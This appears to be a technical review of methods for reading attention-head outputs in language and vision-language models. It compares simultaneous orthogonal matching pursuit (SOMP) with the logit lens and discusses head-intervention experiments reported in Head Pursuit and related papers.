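Vector length affects only which tokens are selected. Once a token is in the set, doubling the length of its vector halves its weight and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Weights on atoms of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable, and reporting the weight multiplied by the length is more informative. For example, $f$ has length 2, so a weight of 0.625 on it adds a vector of length 1.25.

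Neither published algorithm includes a rescaling step, and this omission probably matters more for language models than for CLIP. CLIP compares images and texts by cosine similarity, so the length of a text vector doesn't affect CLIP's classifications, and an implementation can normalise the text vectors without losing anything. But in a language model, the length of a token vector affects the token's logit. The head in the example does add more, on average, to the logit of $f$ than to the logit of $a$.

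This supports keeping the lengths if the goal is to find the tokens whose logits the head changes most. But a basis-based method is meant to reproduce the output with few directions, and a candidate's length does not matter for that. Unnormalised SOMP mixes the two goals, since it selects tokens by their effect on the logits and then scores them by how much of the output they reproduce. It seems cleaner to normalise the atoms for the fit and report the logits separately. Without normalisation, the lists may also favour rare tokens in a model like GPT-2 small, where many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens.

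TextSpan's choices also depend on whether descriptions are normalised before or after projection. It first projects each description onto the span of the head's outputs, which shortens some vectors more than others. Suppose two descriptions have length 1, and their inner products with the outputs both have a variance of 1. If the first lies entirely inside the span and the second has a projected length of 0.5, TextSpan scores them equally. But the second's projected direction explains four times as much variance, because dividing the variance by the squared projected length gives $1/0.5^2 = 4$. Normalising after the projection would make TextSpan prefer the second.

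It is less clear whether that would be an improvement. Only a quarter of the second description's squared length lies inside the head's span, so its text may be a doubtful label for the direction. The explained variance would be higher, but the name would be less closely related to the direction. Normalising before the projection keeps some preference for descriptions that lie more within the head's span.

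### What the sign of a weight means

Like matching pursuit on a single vector, SOMP can choose a token because the head suppresses it. If a head subtracts 6 times the vector of "Paris" on every input, the list of chosen tokens may start with "Paris", and someone who reads only the list would probably conclude that the head promotes that token.

Such heads exist, and Basile and colleagues refer to earlier research on heads that suppress repeated words. But for its examples of specialised heads, *Head Pursuit* lists only the tokens, without their weights. A list that starts with "December" and "July" shows that the head's outputs relate to months, but not whether the head makes those months more likely, less likely, or either depending on the question.

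Centring changes what the sign of a weight means. If a head adds 6 times "north" on half the inputs and nothing on the other half, the uncentred weights are 6 and 0. The centred weights are 3 and −3, although the head never lowers the logit of "north". A negative centred weight therefore means that the head adds less of the token than it does on average, and the average weight is needed to tell whether the head actually lowers the token's logit.

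Even on uncentred outputs, a token's weight can have the opposite sign to its logit, as in the earlier example of orthogonal matching pursuit. In the example with $f$, the output (4, 0, −1) gives $f$ a logit of 3.2 but a final weight of −0.625. Weights and logits also differ if the dictionary contains $a'$, $b$ and $c$ but lacks $a$. SOMP then uses $a'$ for the mean, and $b$ has to cancel the second entry of $a'$. The weights of $b$ become 0.83, −3.17, −1.17 and −1.17, which average −1.17, although its average logit is 0. Subtracting that average gives 2, −2, 0 and 0 again. A token's logit is therefore worth reporting next to its weight, especially when the set contains tokens with similar vectors.

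The logits need a reference point too. Adding the same vector to every row of $U$ doesn't change the logit lens's ranking, but it can completely change SOMP's choices, which depend on absolute values. If three tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 1 on every input, the first has the largest absolute value. If the shared vector lowers each logit by 10, they become −5, −7 and −9, so the third has the largest absolute value.

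This happens in GPT-2 small, whose token vectors share a common direction. Subtracting the mean row from $U$ makes every score relative to the average token, so a negative logit at least means that a token scores below average. Centring should come before normalising the atoms, because it changes their lengths.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids negative weights by using a non-negative version of matching pursuit to describe single directions taken from the weights of CLIP's attention heads. The method selects concepts by their signed inner product with the residual and allows only weights of zero or more in the refit, so each concept adds to the reconstruction instead of correcting for the others. In the earlier example with $x = (1, 2)$ and the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the non-negative fit would leave out the first atom, which needed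 a weight of −1, and use only the second, which reproduces 90 per cent of the squared length of $x$.

Gentile and colleagues also print the weight beside each concept. For one direction, "ocean beach" has a weight of 0.133 and "southern california", the fifth concept, has only 0.021. Without the numbers, readers would naturally give the two labels similar importance. The weights are harder to interpret when concepts overlap. Another direction has "pink red" at 0.314 and "scarlet reds" at 0.147, and the weight for redness is probably split between them.

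A non-negative fit suits a single vector better than a centred dataset. Any token's signed inner products with the deviations sum to zero, so a signed sum can't select a first token. Summing only the positive parts gives half of the absolute sum for every token, so the first pick is the same as before. The reconstruction changes more. In the four-output example, non-negative weights on $b$ and $c$ can reproduce (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) but not their opposites, and the explained variance drops from 100 to 50 per cent. A head that moves a token's logit up and down around an average needs weights of both signs, or a dictionary that also contains the negative of every atom, with labels that show the direction.

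### What to report with a token list

For readers to be able to interpret a basis-based token list, a paper should state:

- whether the authors subtracted the mean output, over which inputs they computed it, and what share of the energy it held;
- whether they rescaled the token vectors to equal length or subtracted the mean row of $U$, and whether they did so before or after any projection;
- whether the algorithm selects tokens by absolute size, variance or signed inner product;
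- the average and spread of each token's weights, multiplied by the length of its vector, along with its average logit;
- whether the reported share is a share of the variance or of the energy, and how many tokens it took to reach it.

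## Token lists from the two readouts compared

*Head Pursuit* compares the two readouts on four of the roughly one thousand attention heads in Mistral-7B. Basile and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version on questions from the 2017 dataset TriviaQA. For each head, they list the first five tokens that SOMP picks from the unembedding matrix and five tokens from the logit lens. The labels in quotation marks are theirs, and the numbering starts at zero.

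| Head | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 ("Politics") | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 ("Nationality") | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 ("Months") | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
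| Layer 30, head 28 ("Numbers") | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

For the nationality head, all five logit-lens tokens concern the United States, while SOMP's tokens cover several nationalities and languages. For the politics head, both lists include "Soviet". The other four tokens are all pandemic words in the logit-lens list, but one pandemic word and three American politicians in SOMP's. The logit-lens lists also include "Sunday" and "breakfast" among the months and three letters among the numbers. "American" and "u" each appear twice, presumably because the vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

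Six of SOMP's twenty tokens also appear in the logit-lens list for the same head: "COVID", "Soviet", "American", "October", "February" and "9". Counting variants such as "Oct" and "October" as one entry reduces the logit lens's twenty tokens to fourteen, and the nationality head accounts for three of the six entries removed.

Basile and colleagues call the logit-lens lists noisier and highly redundant. The table clearly shows the redundancy, but whether "breakfast" is noise depends on what the head does.

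### Two stages of aggregation

Basile and colleagues made one logit-lens list per head by storing the five tokens with the highest logits for each question, then reporting the five that occurred most often overall. This list doesn't rank tokens by mean logit, so the proof that averaged logits depend only on $\mu$ doesn't apply to it directly.

Basile and colleagues apparently used the same prompt averages for the logit lens as for SOMP. Leaving normalisation aside, each question's top five is therefore a ranking by mean logit over the positions in the prompt. For example, a month that the head promotes by 6 at only one of 40 positions scores 0.15, so it ranks below a token that the head promotes by 0.2 at every position.

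The prompt format makes this worse. Every prompt starts with the same instruction, which asks for one to three words and no explanation. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the head's outputs over this instruction are identical for every question. The instruction has about 25 tokens. With a question of 20 tokens, more than half of the outputs in the average don't depend on the question, and the last position, where the model is about to answer, has a weight of about 2 per cent. Both methods therefore have a constant part to describe, and without centring, SOMP too may use some of its picks on it.

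The redundancy has a different cause. A head might write "American" on 40 per cent of questions and "British", "German" and "French" on 20 per cent each, always with the same strength. If each of these words has four close variants in the vocabulary, and different nationalities have perpendicular vectors, then the top five tokens for any question are one word and its variants. The "American" family appears most often across the dataset, so the final list consists of five versions of "American", even though the head writes another nationality on 60 per cent of questions.

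The logit lens gives this list because it lacks SOMP's residual step. After picking "American", SOMP would have no residual left to explain on those questions, so it would pick the other three words next. Ranking tokens by mean logit instead of by count would not change the logit lens's list here.

SOMP thus differs from the logit lens in at least two ways. It fits all the outputs jointly, and it works on a residual after each pick. Running matching pursuit on the mean output alone could separate these two effects. If this already gave a varied list of nationalities, the residual step would account for the variety, and the spread of the outputs would not be needed to explain it. A simpler control would merge spelling variants in the logit-lens lists and fill the freed places with the next most frequent tokens. *Head Pursuit* does not report results for either control.

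### Variety and faithfulness

By a strict count, 19 of SOMP's 20 tokens fit the labels, with "COVID" as the exception. Only 9 of the logit lens's tokens fit: "Soviet", three forms of "American", three month names and two digits. But this count depends on who chose the labels. Someone who saw only the logit-lens lists might have labeled the first head "Pandemic" and the second "United States". Under those labels, 9 of the logit lens's 10 tokens for these two heads would fit, compared with only 2 of SOMP's 10.

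Basile and colleagues chose the labels themselves and report no rating by people who didn't know which method had produced a list. They also used SOMP to find the four heads, which they present as examples of specialised heads, and this favours heads with clean SOMP lists. A fairer sample would include heads picked at random, or heads with unusually clean logit-lens lists. The lists all come from one model and one dataset. Maiorca reprints them in his thesis without adding a rating or further heads.

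The label "Politics" is too neat for the politics head, because it describes the last four tokens SOMP picks better than the first, "COVID". Since SOMP picks "COVID" too, the token is not just an artefact of the logit lens. TriviaQA is older than Covid-19, so the head can't be writing "COVID" because a question asks about it. Perhaps the head writes a broad direction for recent public affairs, and "COVID" is the closest token to it. "COVID" could also belong to the constant part of the head's output.

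Some of the apparent noise in the other lists may also reflect what the heads do. "Sunday" and "breakfast" are both words for times, so the months head may deal with dates and times more generally. The letters in the last list may mean that the head, like some in Gemma3-12B, writes single characters, including digits. If so, SOMP's list is easier to label but leaves out part of what the head does.

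The two lists are even harder to compare because they treat sign differently. A token enters the logit-lens list only if it gets one of the highest logits on some questions, so the head promotes it there, at least relative to other tokens. This is true of the six shared tokens, but the head could be suppressing SOMP's other fourteen, including "Obama".

The variety in SOMP's lists is informative, because each new token has to overlap with something that the earlier ones left unexplained. A list of five nationalities is therefore evidence that one nationality isn't enough to describe the head's output. But the overlap may be small, since much of a token's vector can lie outside the span of the head's outputs. *Head Pursuit* doesn't report what share of the head's output each five-token list reproduces, so the reader can't tell whether the five months describe most of that output or a small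 part that happens to have a clear theme.

Computing this share for both lists would directly test faithfulness. SOMP picks its tokens to fit the data, so the test should use questions left out of the selection. Including the logit-lens list after merging variants would also help, because otherwise SOMP could score higher just by having more distinct tokens.

### The logit lens on single inputs

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the logit lens isn't the main source of the noise. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in an image. To find the heads that matter for the answer, they blocked image information in a random 75 per cent of the heads, 10,000 times per image, and recorded the logit of the correct word each time. They then fitted a linear regression to predict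 the logit from which heads were left intact. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution.

For images of a dog, a boat and a donut, they applied the logit lens to the five heads with the largest coefficients and printed the top ten tokens for each. Choosing heads by coefficient is fairer than choosing those with readable lists, because it depends only on how much each head contributes to the answer. Four heads appear for more than one image. Their first five tokens are below, and a dash means the head wasn't among the five selected for that image.

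| Head | Dog | Boat | Donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 5 | dog, dogs, Dog, dog, pu | – | Bak, dess, pas, bread, cookies |
| Layer 15, head 22 | dog, fetch, water, Dog, dogs | – | Baker, bread, dess, Bak, rum |
| Layer 14, head 29 | NR, Nature, Safari, fis, beaut | fish, boat, cru, Fish, water | 食 ("food"), jed, 料 ("material"), Unidos, chef |
| Layer 17, head 18 | – | boats, ships, vessels, vessel, кораб (from the Russian for "ship") | ourd, oca, Bak, onn, urn |

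About ten of the fifteen full lists clearly relate to the object, and most of the others contain at least a few relevant words. All five boat lists are easy to read. Near-duplicates are as common as in the Mistral lists, and one list has four versions of "dog" at the top. The word "donut" never appears, probably because it isn't a single token in this vocabulary. SOMP with the same dictionary couldn't select it either.

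Head 5 in layer 20 gives dog words for the dog and bakery words for the donut, and the two lists have no token in common. If all dog images gave the first list and all donut images the second, the counting rule from *Head Pursuit* would return only dog words on a dataset with twice as many dogs as donuts. The aggregation would lose half of what the head does, even though the individual readings were fine. SOMP would have a good chance of picking a token from each group.

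Some of the study's other examples are harder for both readouts. On the dog image, head 26 in layer 14 is one of the five most influential heads, but its top tokens are "oga", "heits", "Ces", "uby" and "rum". Kim and colleagues conclude that some influential heads aren't interpretable in terms of the vocabulary. This head is near the middle of the model, so its contribution may depend on how later layers transform what it writes. SOMP would be unlikely to help, because it uses the same token vectors. It would still return five tokens, although a low reproduced share could be a sign that they are unreliable.

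A single token list is unnecessary if the correct word for each input is known in advance. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) looks for heads that copy written words out of images. It applies the logit lens to each head's output and measures the probability of the word shown in that image. A head that writes "north" for one image and "violin" for the next gets a high score if both are correct, even though its mean output is a mixture. This method works for copying or answering questions, but it can't discover what an unfamiliar head writes.

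### Scoring the lists

No published study seems to score SOMP's tokens against the logit lens's tokens for the same heads. The closest comparison is in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of vector, the hidden states at image positions in 15 vision-language models. It compared the logit lens with two methods that search a collection for the vectors most similar to a given hidden state. EmbeddingLens searches the model's input embeddings, and LatentLens searches hidden states the model produced while reading about three million image captions.

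GPT-5 judged whether the top five words from each method related to the marked part of the image or to the image as a whole. Its agreement with human annotators on 1,020 examples was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It accepted 24 per cent of the logit lens's readings, 32 per cent of EmbeddingLens's and 68 per cent of LatentLens's. So a poor logit-lens list doesn't mean the vector has no readable content. However, LatentLens returned whole words, while the other methods often returned fragments, which may explain part of the gap.

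The scoring rule would also need to change for a comparison with SOMP, because SOMP could score higher under the current rule without being more faithful. Krojer and colleagues count a reading as interpretable if at least one of the five words is relevant, which favours lists of varied words. If each unrelated word had a 20 per cent chance of seeming relevant, five independent words would pass 67 per cent of the time, while five copies of one word would pass only 20 per cent of the time.

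Rating every token separately avoids this problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does so for models trained to have a particular quirk. A language model marks each of the top 100 logit-lens tokens as relevant or irrelevant to a description of the quirk. To estimate how many tokens would seem relevant by chance, the study also rates tokens from models with other quirks against the same description. For attention heads, one could similarly rate the tokens in unrelated heads' lists against the "Months" label. The labels would have to come from something other than the lists, such as the inputs on which the head's output changes most.

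Two token lists can differ greatly and still describe similar content. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) break each row of the unembedding matrix into a few learned features that many tokens share. On Ministral-3-8B, they compared a Jacobian lens fitted to English text with one fitted to Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt. But when they compared features at a single layer, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on up to 78 per cent of prompts. Pairs such as "vaccine" and "COVID", or "California" and "American", might share a feature in this way. Counting shared tokens would miss this overlap, so the six tokens shared by the Mistral lists may understate how far SOMP and the logit lens agree.

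## Testing the readouts by changing attention heads

A head can have a readable token list even if the model doesn't use that head for the topic on the list. To test whether it does, one can change the head's output while the model runs and see how the text changes. Basile and colleagues compare the two readouts this way, using each to rank all the heads for a concept, such as country names, and then changing the top $k$ heads. If a readout has found heads that specialise in the concept, changing them should affect the model's output on that concept more than the rest of its output.

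The SOMP score of a head is the share of its output that the concept's tokens reproduce. The logit-lens score is the mean logit of the same tokens, $\bar{u}_C \cdot \mu$, which depends on the outputs only through their mean. The experiments therefore test whether the mean direction is enough to find the heads that matter, but they don't test the five-token lists themselves.

### What reversing a head does

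The intervention multiplies every output of a chosen head by a constant $\alpha$. Basile and colleagues use $\alpha = -1$ to suppress a concept and $\alpha = 5$ to strengthen it. If the normalising divisor $\sigma$ stays the same, the direct effect on token $j$'s logit is

$$\Delta \ell_j = \frac{(\alpha - 1)\, u_j \cdot h}{\sigma}.$$

Reversing a head thus subtracts twice its direct contribution. If $\sigma$ is also the same for every input, the average change in the concept's logits is $-2\,\bar{u}_C \cdot \mu/\sigma$, which is proportional to the logit-lens score. So on the data used for scoring, no other choice of $k$ heads would directly lower the concept's average logit by more.

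This should favour the logit lens. Its score also accounts for sign: a head that suppresses the concept gets a negative mean logit, whereas SOMP can give such a head a high score. But reversing a head also affects later layers, and a lower average logit doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct answers. A correct answer to a question about Japan depends on the logit of "Japan" at the position where the model answers, not on the average logit of all countries over the whole prompt.

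### Country questions

The main test used Mistral-7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, where country names make up over 6 per cent of the test set answers. Basile and colleagues ranked the heads on training questions and measured performance on separate questions with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

Reversing 8 of the heads chosen by SOMP, or 0.8 per cent of the total, noticeably lowered the score on country questions. Reversing more heads lowered the score on other questions more slowly than the score on country questions. Reversing the heads chosen by the logit lens harmed both groups of questions equally, so those heads matter for answering trivia questions, but not for countries in particular.

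As a control, Basile and colleagues reversed ten random sets of heads. Each set had the same number of heads in each layer as SOMP's selection and excluded the heads SOMP had chosen. Reversing these sets had no significant effect.

Even a perfect selection of heads would probably lower performance on the other questions somewhat, because the model may, for instance, need to recall a country to answer a question about a city. Comparing the scores on the two groups of questions is therefore more informative than either score alone.

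### Toxic text

In the next experiment, Mistral-7B responded to prompts from two datasets designed to elicit offensive text, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). A second language model extracted the offensive words from the responses, and this list, which was bound to be incomplete, served as the concept for ranking heads. After the top heads were reversed, a separately trained classifier counted the toxic responses. The results below give this count relative to the unmodified model, so 0.83 means 17 per cent fewer toxic responses.

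| Dataset | Heads reversed | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

SOMP's heads had the larger effect in five of the six comparisons, but the logit lens's heads had a slightly larger effect on TET with 8 heads. Most of the gaps are small. The logit lens also found heads that contribute to toxic text, so the mean direction is still useful here.

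Basile and colleagues also counted offensive words that they had left out of the list used to select heads. When they reversed 32 of the heads SOMP selected, the count fell to 0.72 on RTP and 0.56 on TET, so the effect isn't limited to the words on the list. When they reversed only 8 heads, the count on RTP stayed at 1.00, even though the classifier flagged fewer responses.

Neither measure captures whether the responses remained coherent, and a model that produced garbled text might also produce less toxicity. Damaging random heads didn't reduce toxicity, but the selected heads might still be important for writing in general. The country experiment is stronger evidence of a specific effect because it also measured performance outside the concept.

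### Image classification

Basile and colleagues then tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model whose language part is a version of Mistral-7B. They scored its heads on their outputs at the image positions, averaged over each image, using the class names as the concept. The model had to answer with one name from a list. The six datasets contain digits (MNIST and SVHN), satellite and aerial images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each cell shows accuracy relative to the unmodified model, first for the heads selected with SOMP and then for those selected with the logit lens.

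| Dataset | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| SVHN | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.24 |
| EuroSAT | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.66 |
| RESISC45 | 0.91 / 1.03 | 0.82 / 1.03 | 0.46 / 0.48 |
| DTD | 1.01 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 1.04 | 0.58 / 1.02 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 / 0.48 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

Changing the heads SOMP selected lowered accuracy more in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is DTD with 8 heads, where neither selection had much effect. In three of the 17, including MNIST with 32 heads, the difference is only 0.02. The two readouts may select many of the same digit heads when the selection is large enough, or different heads that lower accuracy by similar amounts.

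A lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that a head specialises in the classes, so Basile and colleagues chose heads for one dataset and measured the loss of accuracy on another. Similar datasets, such as the two digit sets, tended to share heads, and intervening on the heads chosen for one tended to lower accuracy on the other. Interventions on the digit heads also made the model worse at recognising traffic signs, some of which contain numbers. This pattern would be hard to explain if SOMP picked heads that matter for every task.

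It is less clear that the heads recognise anything. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing 32 of SOMP's heads reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.00. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the models cannot have been guessing at random. They may have stopped writing valid answers, or avoided the correct digit because the reversed heads suppressed it. In either case, the models could still have recognised the digit.

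Basile and colleagues report no logit-lens results for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3-12B or the larger LLaVA model, so the results for those models only compare SOMP with random selection. The comparison is most useful for small numbers of heads, because reversing many heads can lower accuracy even when they are chosen at random. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 random heads lowered the median accuracy on GTSRB to 0.41.

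### Words in captions

The two readouts differed most when LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote captions for photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. Basile and colleagues counted words for colours, sentiments and quantities in the captions and measured their quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones written by people. The table shows the results of reversing heads, again relative to the unmodified model.

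| Concept | Heads | Concept words, SOMP | Concept words, logit lens | CIDEr, SOMP | CIDEr, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Colours | 16 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiments | 16 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
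| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Reversing 8 heads chosen by SOMP removed nearly three quarters of the colour words, while reversing those chosen by the logit lens didn't change the number of colour words. The two selections had almost the same effect on caption quality, so greater overall damage can't explain why SOMP's heads removed more colour words. Reversing 16 heads removed only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater".

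The quantity results are more mixed. With 16 or more heads, SOMP's selection removed most of the quantity words but also lowered CIDEr more than the logit lens's selection did. Part of this drop may be due to the missing words, because people writing captions often mention how many people or objects a photograph shows.

Multiplying the outputs by 5 had the opposite effect. With 32 heads, colour words rose to 2.44 times their original number when SOMP selected the heads and 1.19 times when the logit lens did. With 8 heads, sentiment words rose to 4.13 times with SOMP and 1.10 times with the logit lens. A SOMP score doesn't indicate whether a head promotes or suppresses a concept, but these interventions help determine which it is. If most of the selected heads suppressed colours, reversing them should have added colour words and amplifying them should have removed some. The selected heads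 therefore promote the concept as a group, although individual heads may not.

A caption with more concept words isn't necessarily more accurate. After Basile and colleagues amplified 16 quantity heads, the caption "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The new caption has more number words, but the number of people is also different.

A word count needs to be read alongside a measure of caption quality, as results from Gemma3-12B show. Reversing 32 random heads reduced colour words to 0.27, while reversing the 32 heads chosen by SOMP left them at 1.06. But CIDEr for the random sets was 0.25, so the captions had lost most of their quality. Reversing only 8 heads chosen by SOMP reduced colour words to 0.33 and kept CIDEr at 0.97.

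### Why the scores choose different heads

These results favour SOMP for choosing heads, but the two scores differ in more than their treatment of the mean. Most obviously, doubling all of a head's outputs doubles its mean logit but leaves its SOMP score unchanged.

Suppose one head always adds a vector of length 1 that lies entirely along a country direction. A second head always adds a vector of length 10, with a component of 2 along the same direction. The second head has the higher mean logit, 2 against 1, but countries account for 4 per cent of its energy. Reversing it lowers the country logit by 4, twice as much as reversing the first head, but also shifts the rest of the residual stream by a vector of length 19.6.

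This could explain why changing the heads chosen by the logit lens harmed performance on all trivia questions equally. It would also fit the captions the model wrote after 32 such heads were amplified. For quantity, CIDEr fell to 0.54, compared with 0.90 for SOMP, and the number of quantity words fell to a third instead of rising. A useful control would divide each mean logit by the typical length of the head's outputs. If this score selected the same heads as SOMP, the difference would come mainly from the size of the outputs, not from SOMP's use of several directions.

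Another possible reason is a direction that all token vectors share. If $\bar{u}$ is the mean of all token vectors, the logit-lens score splits into

$$\bar{u}_C \cdot \mu = (\bar{u}_C - \bar{u}) \cdot \mu + \bar{u} \cdot \mu.$$

The last term is the same for every concept and has no effect on the model's probabilities, but a head with a large value of $\bar{u} \cdot \mu$ can rank near the top for countries, colours and toxic words alike. The score as Basile and colleagues describe it doesn't subtract this term. Subtracting it would take almost no computation and might make the logit lens's selection more specific.

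Dilution from averaging may also matter. Suppose a head writes one of ten perpendicular colour vectors with strength 6, depending on the image. If it writes each colour equally often, the mean logit of the colours is 0.6. A second head that adds 0.7 to the logit of every colour on every image ranks higher. But reversing the first head lowers the right colour's logit by 12, while reversing the second barely affects which colour the model writes.

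In the caption experiment, even this argument is indirect, because the scores come from the image positions and the model generates the caption at later positions. A head's output at an image position can affect the caption only through attention in later layers. Neither the mean logit at the image positions nor SOMP's score, which uses the same outputs, therefore measures a direct contribution to the caption's words.

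Another weakness is that the random controls match the layers of SOMP's heads but not those of the logit lens's heads. If the heads selected with the logit lens come from layers where any intervention does more or less damage, the published controls wouldn't show it, so each set of heads needs its own layer-matched controls.

Nor do the experiments establish that the variation matters more than the mean. The printed SOMP score includes the mean, and reversing a head's whole output changes both parts. One could separate them by reversing either the deviation or the mean:

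$$h_i' = \mu - \delta_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_i' = -\mu + \delta_i.$$

Both versions preserve the energy of the head's output. If the first version caused most of the loss on country questions, that would mean the model depends mainly on the part that varies. But changing the part that holds more of the energy produces a larger total change, so a fair test would also need random changes of the same size.

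Finally, a word list that the tokenizer splits into fragments or letters can lead to selecting the wrong heads, as it would have for sentiments in Gemma3-12B. SOMP is probably more vulnerable to this than the mean logit, because it can use whichever tokens fit a head best, while the mean logit averages a stray letter with everything else on the list.

### Matching the token to the input

A logit-based score can avoid dilution if one knows the correct token for each input. Let $y_i$ be that token on input $i$, and let $\bar{u}_y$ be the average of the vectors $u_{y_i}$. The average logit of the correct token is then

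$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_{y_i} \cdot h_i = \bar{u}_y \cdot \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_{y_i} - \bar{u}_y) \cdot \delta_i.$$

The first term is the ordinary mean-direction score. The second measures whether the head's output shifts towards the correct token as that token changes between inputs. If the correct token is the same for every input, the second term is zero. For a head that writes each of twelve perpendicular month directions equally often with strength 6, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 5.5, which add up to the correct month's full logit of 6.

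*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses a score of this kind to find retrieval heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the position where the model answers. Most methods for finding these heads examine where a head attends, and an early method gives a head credit only if the model writes the same token that the head attends to. That rule works for copying, but not when the answer depends on the meaning of a passage. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", the name of a person whom the text connects with the tower.

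The new method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), hides a short passage with the relevant fact in a long text. It then calculates how much each position $s$ contributes, through a given head, to the logit of the correct token $y$:

$$\phi_s = a_{ts}\; u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_s.$$

If the passage has $L$ tokens and the head can attend to $N$ positions, the score for that token is

$$\sum_{s\,\text{in passage}} \phi_s \;-\; \frac{L}{N-L} \sum_{s\,\text{outside}} \phi_s.$$

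The method averages this score over the correct answer tokens in trials that the model got mostly right. The subtraction removes any push towards the answer that comes equally from every position, such as a general preference for common tokens. In an illustrative example, a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3 in total. Those other positions contribute an average of 0.23 per 12 positions, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of 4.47. Without the subtraction, the head's score would be 63, most of it from outside the passage.

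Gema and colleagues tested the scores on six models by replacing each top head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average query. The head could then no longer choose positions based on the content of the question, but its matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stayed the same. Its output could therefore still vary with the text, unlike when the output is replaced with $\mu$.

Unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Changing the top 50 heads reduced the score to 0.000. Changing the heads chosen by the strongest published attention-based method in the comparison reduced it to 0.292, and changing random heads had little effect. Changing the top heads left factual recall and arithmetic close to their original levels, but it lowered scores on other tests that require finding information in long texts.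 On one of these, MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

Part of this success comes from the contrast between positions. To measure what the logits add, Gema and colleagues replaced each contribution $\phi_s$ with the attention weight alone and kept everything else the same. With 50 heads, the attention-only version left ROUGE-L in Qwen3-8B at 0.148, whereas LOCOS reduced it to zero. LOCOS was also more damaging in Qwen3-32B, where it left 0.077 compared with 0.346, and in Gemma-3-12B. The two versions performed similarly in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B with 20 heads, the attention-only version was much more damaging, leaving 0.118 compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

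The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so one might object that disabling them is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues respond by changing the heads with the most negative scores, which hardly affected the answers. They interpret these heads as strongly promoting the answer from outside the passage. But a head can also get a negative score by suppressing the answer when it attends to the passage, and disabling such a head shouldn't make the answers worse. The control would be more convincing if it used only heads with a large positive total contribution to the answer's logit.

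A high-scoring head may not matter on its own, either. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching, which copies one head's activation from a run with the passage into a run without it and measures the effect on the answer. The two methods' top ten heads had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching includes a head's effects through later layers, which $\phi_s$ leaves out, and other heads can compensate when a single head is changed.

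LOCOS was not compared with SOMP or with the mean logit of a fixed word list, so its results don't show which readout is better. They suggest that the logit is a reasonable measure when each input has a known answer and the method removes what is common to all positions. SOMP doesn't need the answers, but it also doesn't check whether a head writes the right country for each question, so a head that always wrote the wrong country could have a high SOMP score.

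### Large variance and large effects

SOMP and TextSpan favour directions that account for much of a head's output, on the assumption that these directions are important in the model. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests a related assumption at the end of the model, where no later layer can compensate for a change.

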